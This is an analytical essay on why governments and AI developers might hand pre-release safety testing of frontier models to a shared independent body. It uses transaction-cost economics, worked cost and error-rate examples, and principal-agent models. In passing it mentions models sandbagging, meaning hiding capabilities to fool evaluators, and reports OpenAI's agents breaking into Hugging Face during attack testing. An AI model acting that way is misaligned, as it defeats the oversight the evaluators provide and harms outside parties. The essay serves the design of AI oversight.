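# Why governments and AI developers might delegate pre-deployment safety evaluation to an independent shared body

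## What is delegated, by whom and to whom

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. Testers assess what harm the model could do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these are the most likely to help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the testing themselves, and governments and private organisations do some. In the summer of 2026 the heads of those three developers argued in print for more outside testing. One option is a shared evaluation body, a single organisation that evaluates models on behalf of several developers, several governments, or both.

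Today, the developer of a frontier model mostly decides whether it is safe enough to release, using evidence it has gathered itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure. An internal team tests whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological or nuclear weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may help at either stage, but the developer chooses when and how deeply they are involved. No law requires a developer to let them in, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

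The US government has sometimes overruled developers without a settled procedure. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Developers can therefore release a model unless the government objects,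 but they have no published criteria for when it would.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It works by agreement with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements dating from 2024, and by May 2026 the centre had renegotiated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before release, assessment after release, and research. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the underlying capability. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in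 classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers take part voluntarily. When NIST announced the agreements, it mentioned no minimum testing period, no right to publish findings and no power to delay a release. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre also lacks permanent legal standing. This administration renamed the centre, and a later one could presumably close it just as easily.

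The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and in 2025 became CAISI, the abbreviation most of the 2026 documents use. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now gives it a third name and still lists it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The agreements may matter less than the state of the organisation behind them. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent head, and that it had published no research since it abruptly stopped releasing its reports on AI systems.

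The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It gives the United Kingdom its own testing regime, as ITPro noted in *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

Private evaluators get access to AI systems through contracts with developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, another non-profit, tests for knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as one-off deals whose terms outsiders rarely see and which give the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

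In one case where the terms became public, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced its plans to fit, then received only four days. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Evaluators have their own reasons to ask for more time, which is grounds for some skepticism about the general complaint. SecureBio's count is harder to dismiss because it comes from a formal disclosure that gives both the agreed and actual periods.

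### Four tasks

Delegation is a revocable grant of authority from one party, the principal, to another, the agent, which is supposed to act on the principal's behalf. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to its use in AI research for an AI system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions.) In AI testing, the principals are governments and developers. Evaluation includes writing the tests, running them, judging what the results mean, and deciding on release. A principal can delegate any of these tasks and keep the rest.

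Whoever writes the tests has more power than it seems, because the tests determine which problems can be found. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking went through can record a success where a test that follows every step would find a serious mistake. Having an outsider run the first test would make it "independent," but it could still miss the mistake.

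Running the tests takes access to the model, computing power, and time. SecureBio's four days were a constraint on this task.

Judging the results is a separate skill, because the same score can support different conclusions. A model that does well on questions about pathogens may be able to help make a weapon, or it may only know microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar example to explain why outsiders might review a developer's methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is also hard to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Someone has to judge how far the results apply there, and the  	conclusion may depend on who does it.

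Deciding whether to release a model requires weighing its remaining risk against considerations such as revenue, competition, benefits to users and national security. Expertise in testing does not qualify anyone to make that judgment. This is a decent argument for leaving the decision with an accountable government, but a weaker one for leaving it with the company, which earns revenue from the release.

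Current outside testing mostly stops short of the last two tasks. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outside assessors: to confirm the developer's own work, to test its claims by different methods, and to supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. In all three, the assessor may offer a judgement, but the developer decides how much weight to give it. An evaluator that only runs other people's tests and returns the scores for others to interpret puts very little check on a developer that wants to release a model, however well it does this work.

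### "Independent" and "shared"

Nearly every evaluator calls itself independent. Readers can check this claim by asking who funds the evaluator, who appoints and removes its leaders, who grants it access to models, and who controls what it publishes.

METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its access to non-public models, and the free computing that comes with its use of the companies' products, give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Developers grant that access and can end it. Public money pays for CAISI, so no developer can cut its funding, but the administration can remove its leaders. In April 2026 it removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His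 successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could soften the findings; others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre money and attention. METR is more independent of the government and CAISI is more independent of developers' money, so calling either one "independent" tells a reader very little without specifying of whom.

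These headings do not cover personal ties, which no funding rule removes. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Of these measures, cooling-off periods would affect a small field most, and NPR's sources estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

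A body is shared if several principals give it one joint mandate, regardless of how many companies' models it tests. CAISI tests models from five developers but answers to one government, so it is not a shared body. A private evaluator with contracts at four companies is not quite one either, because each client can rewrite or end its own contract. A client with its own contract can quietly drop an evaluator that delivers bad news, whereas a member of a joint arrangement has to persuade the others or leave publicly.

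Several existing kinds of organisation come close to this and differ on a definite point.

- A contractor works for one principal on terms that the principal sets. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff Anthropic has agreed to embed as evaluators, is in this position.
- An industry association speaks for its members. The Frontier Model Forum publishes accounts of what its member companies do or are considering, and explicitly declines to present them as prescribed standards.
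- A regulator has authority over companies that those companies never granted and cannot take back. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets binding standards, whatever carmakers think of it.
- A standards committee writes criteria and leaves the testing to others. AEF-1 sets out conditions for a good evaluation, and adopting it does not evaluate any model.

A government could also license several private verifiers that compete for developers' business, as the non-profit Fathom proposes. These verifiers might be independent, but they would not be a single shared body.

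### Hassabis's proposal and its rivals

The most developed plan for a shared body is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In it, Hassabis calls on the United States to set up a "Standards Body" modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokerage industry. It makes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would also get most of its funding from industry, enough to hire leading technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Leading developers have since begun planning such a body, the Standards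 Authority for Frontier AI.

The body would decide which models to assess. It would choose a set of benchmarks, update them regularly, and treat any model above the thresholds as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes it openly. Models from start-ups and universities that fall below the thresholds would be exempt. At first, developers would submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, as well as signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. If the situation became serious enough, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

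The plan moves the four tasks at different speeds:

| Task | United States, late 2026 | Hassabis's plan at the start | Hassabis's plan later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Developers; outside evaluators for their own tests | The body, in consultation with developers | The body alone, using tests that developers have not seen |
| Running them | Developers, CAISI, private evaluators | The body, with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories for national security | The same, with help from private auditors |
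| Judging the results | Developers | The body reviews; developers draw their own conclusions | The body |
| Deciding on release | Developers, unless Washington intervenes | Developers | In effect the body, for the US market |

A compulsory pass merges the last two tasks, because whoever sets the pass mark also decides on release. A body that began as an adviser would therefore acquire a veto without being explicitly given one. Hassabis does not name who would enforce the requirement. A private organisation cannot bar a company from the US market on its own authority, so Congress or a federal agency would have to back the requirement.

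Hassabis writes that passing the tests could "quickly" become compulsory, while the body would "eventually" build up the capacity to write its own secret tests. If it happens in that order, developers will for a time help write the tests that the law requires them to pass. This seems to be the weakest point in the design, and it can be fixed by making passes compulsory only once the secret tests are ready.

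The plan allows "up to 30 days" for evaluation before release. This is a maximum, so a developer that submitted its model four days before release would comply with the rule as Hassabis states it. The full 30 days would be generous compared with current practice, since they contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 describes as often necessary and five times what SecureBio had for Astra. The plan's provisions for independence cover funding and the make-up of the board, but not who controls publication of the findings, even though CAISI's recent findings have gone unpublished.

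Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI publicly praised the proposal, but Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each outlined a different arrangement. According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. In the *Financial Times*, Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and those that did not comply would risk losing access to frontier models and markets.

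Axios considers the three proposals close to agreement, and they are close on outside testing before release, but they differ more in their principals. Amodei's agency would have one principal, the US government. It would regulate developers without answering to them, so it would not be a shared body. Hassabis's body would answer to the government that oversees it and, to some extent, to the companies that fund it. Altman's forum would have many governments as principals, with one leading. A developer could leave Hassabis's body during the voluntary phase but could never leave Amodei's agency.

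Hassabis's plan and Altman's both depend on foreign developers having a reason to submit their models. TechCentral, in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, found no explanation in Hassabis's plan of how a US-anchored body would compel Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to do so. The only incentive he offers is access to the US market, which matters little to a developer that lets anyone download its model for free. China has called for a global AI organisation that is open to all countries and not led by the United States.

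### What a review before release cannot catch

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computer systems. Because the testing itself caused the damage, a review timed to a public release would have come too late to prevent it.

Brundage and colleagues had argued more generally in January that a model can do harm even if its developer never deploys it in a product for outsiders. They concluded that auditors should examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. For a shared body, this would mean starting evaluation earlier, perhaps when a developer first uses a model internally or first runs a dangerous test on it. This arrangement would be much more intrusive. The body's staff would have to be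 present while the model was still changing and see training methods that the developer guards closely, and the developer could no longer choose when to call them in.

The incident also complicates the case for shared testing, because a body that takes over dangerous tests also takes over the risk that a test escapes containment. It would hold several companies' most capable models, some with their safeguards removed, and run them on the same tasks that went wrong at OpenAI. NIST now lists key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a shared body would need to adopt these or similar practices before accepting its first model.

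Review before release is still useful. A criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon usually has to wait until the developer offers the model to the public, so evaluation for that danger needs to be finished by the release date. But agents can cause damage inside a developer's own test environment before release, so evaluation for that danger has to happen earlier. "Pre-deployment" evaluation can cover both dangers only if it begins well before anyone has set a release date.

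### Why delegate at all

Principals have five main reasons to delegate some of this work. The first is cost. Each pairing of a developer with an evaluator brings transaction costs (the expense of finding, negotiating with and monitoring a partner) on top of the cost of testing, and a single shared body might avoid most of them. The second is expertise, since few governments employ people who can write a good test for a frontier model or recognize a bad one. The third is credibility. A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model suffers from a commitment problem, because others expect that the developer will later benefit from breaking it. A trustee, a delegate chosen because it will not follow the principal's wishes of the moment, might make the promise believable. The fourth is information, which a company may give more readily to a neutral body than to a rival or a regulator. The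 fifth is politics, since a minister may prefer that someone else announce that a popular product failed. Delegating for any of these reasons risks agency loss, the harm to a principal when its delegate pursues other aims or makes too little effort. The best-known form is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, and critics already raise this concern about the 2026 proposals. How much power a principal must delegate depends on its reason. To save money or borrow expertise, it need only delegate the writing and running of tests, but to make a promise believable, it must give up some control over the verdict.

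## When pooled testing costs less than separate testing

The cost of testing a model includes the testing itself and the transaction costs of arranging it. A shared body can reduce both, because it does the work once and needs fewer agreements, but it also costs money to set up and govern. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1930s.

### Make or buy

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market is costly. A manufacturer that hired a different supplier for every task would have to discover the prices and negotiate a contract each time. It can avoid much of this by hiring employees and directing them, but management also costs money, and more so as the firm grows. A firm should therefore take on tasks until one more would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

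That left open which tasks belong inside, a question Oliver Williamson took up most fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He assumed that no contract can cover every eventuality and that some people will exploit the gaps. The choice then depends on how specific the assets are, how uncertain the work is and how often it recurs. An asset is specific if it loses much of its value outside one relationship, like a mould that fits only one carmaker's door. Buyers can safely get standard goods from a market, because either side can find another partner. When the assets are specific, the work is uncertain and the need recurs, Williamson expected a single organisation to do the work in-house.

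Model evaluators often do not know what they are looking for until they find it, so a contract that fixes the scope and number of days in advance may run out just as a result becomes interesting. Each major release also needs new testing.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish tests that work on any model from tests that have to be built around a particular one. A set of virology questions can be used on any model, but drawing out a dangerous capability by hand requires the tester to try prompts and tools on a particular model and keep adjusting them. Developing such a method may require as much access to the model as running the final test. Tests for some dangers, such as deception, are even more model-specific because these dangers are hard to assess without looking at the model's inner workings.

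Taken literally, the theory predicts that developers will run the deepest tests themselves, as they already do, because specific, uncertain and frequent tests are cheapest to run inside the company. But Williamson's buyer and seller bear the consequences of a bad choice, whereas most victims of a dangerous model would be neither developers nor evaluators. A government that cares about those people has its own make-or-buy decision. It can build an institute, as Britain has, or get the tests from someone else. A shared body also fits rather well with a middle course Williamson mentioned, in which parties that each need a specialised arrangement too rarely to justify its cost combine their demand.

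### Congress as a buyer

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied this reasoning to politics in *Delegating Powers* (1999). The US Congress can write detailed policy in its own committees (making) or leave the details to an executive agency (buying). Committees are slow and often lack technical knowledge. Agencies know more but may follow the president's aims instead of Congress's. Epstein and O'Halloran argued that legislators delegate when they expect the agency to cause them less trouble than their own committees would.

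A study of 257 major laws from the decades after the Second World War measured how much discretion each law gave the executive and how tightly procedural limits constrained it. The main finding was that Congress gave the executive less discretion under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress. In those periods, Congress also tended to place authority further from the president, for instance in independent commissions. The data cover only laws that passed, and they measure the discretion written into those laws, which may differ from what agencies actually used.

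Extending this from one legislature to several governments is a guess, though a natural one. It suggests that a government that distrusts the other members will not share its testing just to save money. It also suggests that a Congress at odds with the president would rather fund an independent body than CAISI, whose leaders the administration can remove.

### A worked example

Suppose six governments want models from five developers tested. If every government signs an agreement with every developer, that makes 6 × 5 = 30 agreements, compared with 6 + 5 = 11 if each party signs with one hub.

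*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a diagram of the same contrast to argue for a hub. The proposed consortium would bring developers and outside evaluators into one organisation to coordinate evaluations and produce standards. Counting agreements somewhat overstates a hub's advantage, because its members have to settle on one set of terms, which is harder than a deal between two parties. If each of the hub's 11 agreements costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a bilateral one, the hub's agreements cost more in total.

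The duplicated work probably matters more. Suppose a test suite costs 10 units to build and 1 unit to use on each model. A government that builds its own suite and tests five models spends 10 + 5 = 15 units, so six governments spend 90. A shared body builds one suite and tests each model once for 15 units, plus the cost of running the body. Pooling is cheaper as long as running the body costs less than 75 units.

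With *G* governments, *D* developers, a suite that costs *F* and a test that costs *c*, pooled testing costs less than separate testing if the shared body's running cost is below (*G* − 1)(*F* + *Dc*). Agency loss counts as an additional cost of pooling. If the six governments together would pay 20 units to avoid the risk that the body neglects their interests, the limit on the running cost falls from 75 to 55.

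The limit depends heavily on how many governments would otherwise run their own tests. It falls from 75 to 15 if two would do so instead of six. A government that would not have tested anything saves no money by joining a shared body. It takes on a new expense for a new service, which may be worth buying for reasons other than savings.

Governments that already have an institute also gain less. If running the body costs 30 units and the six members split the total of 45 equally, each pays 7.5. A government with no test suite saves half of the 15 it would have spent alone. A government that has already built its suite needs only 5 more units to test the five models, so it would pay more by joining. The members with the most to contribute therefore have the weakest financial reason to join on equal terms. This changes once the old suite is no longer adequate for newer models and they would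 have to spend the 10 units again, which may happen soon in this field.

Five evaluators that each serve one developer spend 11 units each, or 55 in total, while a single evaluator serving all five developers spends 15. All 40 units of saving come from reusing the suite. If the single evaluator had to rebuild the suite for every model, it would also spend 55 and save nothing. Even then, six governments that test the same five models would benefit from pooling, since separate testing would cost them 330 units and shared testing 55. The cost argument is therefore stronger for a body that serves several governments than for one that only serves several developers.

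### What six tests catch that one would miss

Duplicate testing can be worth its cost. Suppose each test misses a real danger 30% of the time. If six governments test separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all six miss it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. A single shared test misses it 30% of the time, more than 400 times as often. If the danger could kill many people, that difference may be well worth 75 units.

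The 0.07% figure is correct only if the evaluators' errors are unrelated, and they probably are not. Evaluators draw on the same public benchmarks, hire from the same small field and depend on developers for access. A model that conceals a capability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could fool all six in the same way.

In a simple model, 10 of the 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that every test shares, and the remaining errors are independent. Each test still misses 30% of dangers, but all six miss any danger in the blind spot, so together they miss just over 10%. Using six tests instead of one therefore cuts the miss rate by a factor of three, rather than the factor of 400 expected if all errors were independent, and a seventh test would add almost nothing.

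| Arrangement (illustrative) | Cost | All tests miss, unrelated errors | All tests miss, 10-point shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six governments, six suites | 90 | 0.07% | 10.0% |
| One body, one suite | 15 + running cost | 30% | 30% |
| One body, two suites from separate teams | 30 + running cost | 9% | 14.4% |
| One body, three suites from separate teams | 45 + running cost | 2.7% | 11.0% |

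A shared body can recover some of the redundancy lost by pooling if it commissions several test suites from separate teams. With a running cost of 30 units, a body that commissions three suites spends 75, compared with 90 for separate testing, and does nearly as well in the last column. The calculation assumes that teams working for one body disagree as freely as teams in six countries, but they may not, particularly if one director decides what the results mean.

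The body could also put the money into a single better test. At the same running cost, it could spend 60 units on testing, four times the cost of the basic test, before its total matched that of separate testing. To equal the six separate tests in the last column, it would have to reduce its miss rate from 30% to 10%. More time and deeper access might achieve that, and might also uncover part of the blind spot. If the separate tests' errors were unrelated, the single test would have to reach a miss rate of 0.07%, which is not achievable on any plausible budget. The case for a single strong test therefore depends on how often existing tests miss the same dangers. Somebody could measure this by giving several evaluators the same model with a known danger planted in it.

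Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and any flag stops a release, six independent tests will stop about 26% of safe models. Developers would press for a way to settle disagreements between evaluators. That would require an organisation with authority over all six evaluators, which is a step towards a shared body.

Leaving evaluators to themselves also doesn't guarantee that each danger gets several checks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators known to be active in September 2023. Three studied some kind of deception, while only one, the RAND Corporation, studied biological risks. The list was not exhaustive, but it shows how evaluators working separately can give some dangers more attention than others. A hub could assign the work and leave the testing to different organisations.

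### Hold-up

Specific investments also create a bargaining problem that economists call hold-up. Before signing a contract, an evaluator can choose among several developers. After signing, it spends money on tools that work only with one developer's systems, which weakens its bargaining position.

Suppose an evaluator agrees to a fee of 12 units, expecting to spend 10 on tools and 1 on testing. Once it has built the tools, it can't recover the 10 units by walking away. If the tools are useless elsewhere, the evaluator is better off accepting any fee above 1 than leaving, so the developer can reopen the deal and offer 2. If the evaluator could earn 7 units by using the same tools and staff for another client, it would refuse anything below 8.

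In model testing, the developer is more likely to pressure the evaluator over access than over the fee. It can shorten the testing period, narrow the scope or ask to approve the report, and the evaluator knows that refusing could end its access. Even if no one makes a threat, an evaluator that foresees this hold-up may never build tools specific to one developer. It will instead use general tests that it can sell anywhere, which are often shallower.

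The evidence for hold-up is mixed even in the industry that economists cite most. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, had exploited its position until GM bought it in 1926. Coase re-examined the history and concluded in 2000 that no hold-up had occurred. In AI testing, SecureBio reduced its plans to fit five days and then received four, which could be explained equally well by hold-up or a rushed launch. METR's admission that access gives it a reason to keep relations cordial is better evidence because it describes the incentive directly.

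A shared body is harder for any one developer to pressure. If one of five developers withdraws, the body keeps the other four and the parts of its test suite that work on any model, while the developer has to explain its departure to every government in the arrangement. This protection is weaker if the developer that withdraws has the most capable model, because the body loses much of its purpose if it cannot test that model. Thurnherr and colleagues mention a more direct remedy, which is that governments could require developers to give particular evaluators access.

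Pooling can also reverse the problem by giving the evaluator power over the developer. Once a developer needs a pass from a single body, as it eventually would under Hassabis's plan, it can't turn to another evaluator, and the body can demand more documents or more time with little consequence to itself. Rival evaluators would limit that power, though competition between them has other problems.

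### How many people a public body would need

The running cost determines the result of the worked example, and nobody has published a good figure for it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, comparing auditing in nine industries or systems. Eight were in the United States: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was large online platforms in the European Union.

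They rated each case high, medium or low on seven factors, using whatever measures they could find, such as the invasiveness of the tests for the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the salaries of comparable specialists for the rarity of the skills. They call four of the factors together criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much verification costs and how sensitive the information is. Government bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts.

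From this they derived a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical, because a critical audit needs an auditor that the company neither chooses nor pays. The second is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. The third is to choose an auditor that fits both answers. For frontier models, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. A private market under public supervision could handle standard benchmarks and audits of a company's management and security.

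The comparison shows how governments divide auditing, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness or establish causes. Following earlier work on transaction costs, they assume that an arrangement performs well when it suits the conditions. That assumption is reasonable for aviation, which has had decades to correct its mistakes, but a young industry may have an unsuitable auditor because nobody has changed it yet.

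They estimated staff by dividing the number of people who do audit work at each US agency by the industry's revenue, then scaling the result to their figure of $25 billion for American generative AI revenue in 2024.

| Audit | Agency staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
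| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a public body that directly audits frontier AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff. The largest figure in the table is the least reliable because it is scaled up from about 40 people and a nuclear plant cybersecurity market of roughly $0.36 billion. A small error in either number becomes an error of hundreds of staff after scaling.

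The scaling also works less well now that the American industry is several times larger than $25 billion. At $100 billion, the aviation ratio would call for 2,400 to 3,600 people, but a model that sells four times as many subscriptions does not need four times as much testing. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that industry size need not track the demand for audits.

Their second method is more convincing. They asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to audit one model, at the time and one to three years later if the risks proved critical. For the later period, which includes 2026, the answers were 10 to 100 people for a month on each of four demanding kinds of test, and 3 to 20 people for a month to judge the results. The total is 43 to 420 person-months per model. Assuming five developers each release three major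 models a year, a public body would need 54 to 525 full-time staff for this work. "Hundreds" is still a fair summary, although the range is almost too wide to use for budgeting.

Stein and colleagues do not give a total cost, and they could not obtain the price of an average audit in the industries they studied. In their salary data, a machine-learning engineer earned about $182,000 a year, so 300 engineers would cost roughly $55 million a year before computing power and office space. CAISI's entire $10 million would cover about 55 such salaries.

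These numbers support pooling more strongly than the invented ones. If six governments each hired 300 specialists, they would need 1,800 in total, in a field that currently consists of a few dozen organisations. Most of those governments could not fill the posts at any salary they could defend to taxpayers.

According to the same study, the tests that most need a public body often involve sensitive information, and governments do not readily share classified material with each other. An international body might therefore have to leave some of the most expensive tests to its members. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating this limit, since much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. For example, evaluators can measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory procedure.

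### Who did the work when governments tested together

Governments have already tried pooling on a small scale. An international network of AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to classify the work of the ten member institutes, counting 29 roles in total. They distinguished authority over design (who chose the tasks and scoring) from authority over infrastructure (who controlled the computers and access to the model).

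In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Britain and Singapore had a leading role in all three. Australia ran tests in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office each ran them in one. The reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them within its framework.

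National income does not explain this, since Canada was in much the same position as Kenya. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may not mention every institute that ran models, and that Canada may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis. The exercises were also easier than testing before release, because developers had already made the models available to download. The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the language tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A developer would probably let fewer institutes run an unreleased model, which would concentrate control further.

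The joint tests also provide an example of correlated error. Adan and colleagues report that in the second exercise, human reviewers disputed more than 5% of the automated scorer's judgements for six of the ten languages, and 18.9% for Japanese. In the third, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When ten institutes rely on one scorer, they share its mistakes. The human reviewers found these mistakes because the exercise included a second opinion, an expense that a body created to save money will be tempted to cut.

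A government that stops running its own tests may also lose the ability to notice the shared body's mistakes or to leave it. In the worked example's terms, it has made an investment specific to the hub and can itself be held up. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should get direct access to models, lead at least one part of the testing, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. If all six governments in the example ran one shared suite on all five models, the total cost would be 10 + 30 = 40 units instead of 15. They would give up a third of the 75 units that full pooling saves, but each could still check results for itself.

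## When it pays to rely on a body that knows more

A government with no testers of its own saves nothing by joining a shared body, but it may learn things it could not have found out alone. The argument for relying on experts has three premises: the government is unsure what to do, the body can find out more than the government can, and the two have roughly the same aims. Political scientists often study these premises with a small mathematical model that shows exactly when better knowledge can make up for different aims.

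### Weighing bias against uncertainty

Suppose a government has to decide how many weeks a developer should spend strengthening a model's safeguards before release. Some number of weeks is right, given how dangerous the model is, but the government does not know it. In the standard model, the government loses the square of the distance between its decision and the right one, so a two-week mistake costs 4 and a four-week mistake costs 16. (The model treats a delay that is too long as no better than one that is equally too short, which anyone worried about biological weapons would dispute.)

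If the government decides alone, its best choice is its average estimate, and its expected loss is the variance of its uncertainty, *V*. With an average estimate of six weeks and a standard deviation of three weeks, *V* is 9.

A delegate studies the AI model and arrives at a better estimate, *e*, of the right number, *x*. The error that remains, *e* − *x*, averages zero and has variance *S*. But the delegate's aims differ from the government's, so it adds a bias, *b*, and chooses *e* + *b*. A cautious delegate might want two weeks more than the government would want if it knew the same facts. The government's loss is then

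(*e* + *b* − *x*)² = *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *x*) + (*e* − *x*)².

The middle term averages zero and the last term averages *S*, so the average loss from delegating is *b*² + *S*. The government should delegate when *b*² + *S* < *V*.

| Uncertainty alone (*V*) | Uncertainty the delegate cannot remove (*S*) | Bias (*b*) | Cost of delegating (*b*² + *S*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Delegate |
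| 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 10.25 | Decide alone |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 10 | Decide alone |

With *S* at 4, delegation pays until the bias reaches about 2.2 weeks. With *S* at 6, the limit is about 1.7.

The condition also depends on what the principal already knows. A developer that built the model might start with a *V* of only 3. An outside body with an *S* of 4 could not improve on that even if it shared the developer's aims. The expertise argument therefore applies mainly to governments, and to developers only where outsiders know something the developers don't.

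If two delegates are equally well informed, the principal should choose the one whose aims are closer to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. (A principal that wants to make a promise believable may do better with a trustee whose aims differ.) When one delegate is better informed, the other can still be the better choice if its aims are closer to the principal's. A developer's own safety team might have an *S* of 1 but, under commercial pressure, want three weeks less than the government, for a loss of 10. A public institute with an *S* of 4 and a bias of one week has a loss of 5, so the government should prefer it despite its poorer information.

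A shared body's preferences can't be equally close to those of all its principals. Suppose that three governments, given the same facts, would require four, six and eight and a half weeks, and that the body would require six. If *S* is 4 and *V* is 9 for each government, their losses from delegating are 8, 4 and 10.25. The most cautious government stays out because its loss would exceed *V*. It could still join if the body ran the tests and let each member reach its own verdict.

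### Why biased experts give vague advice

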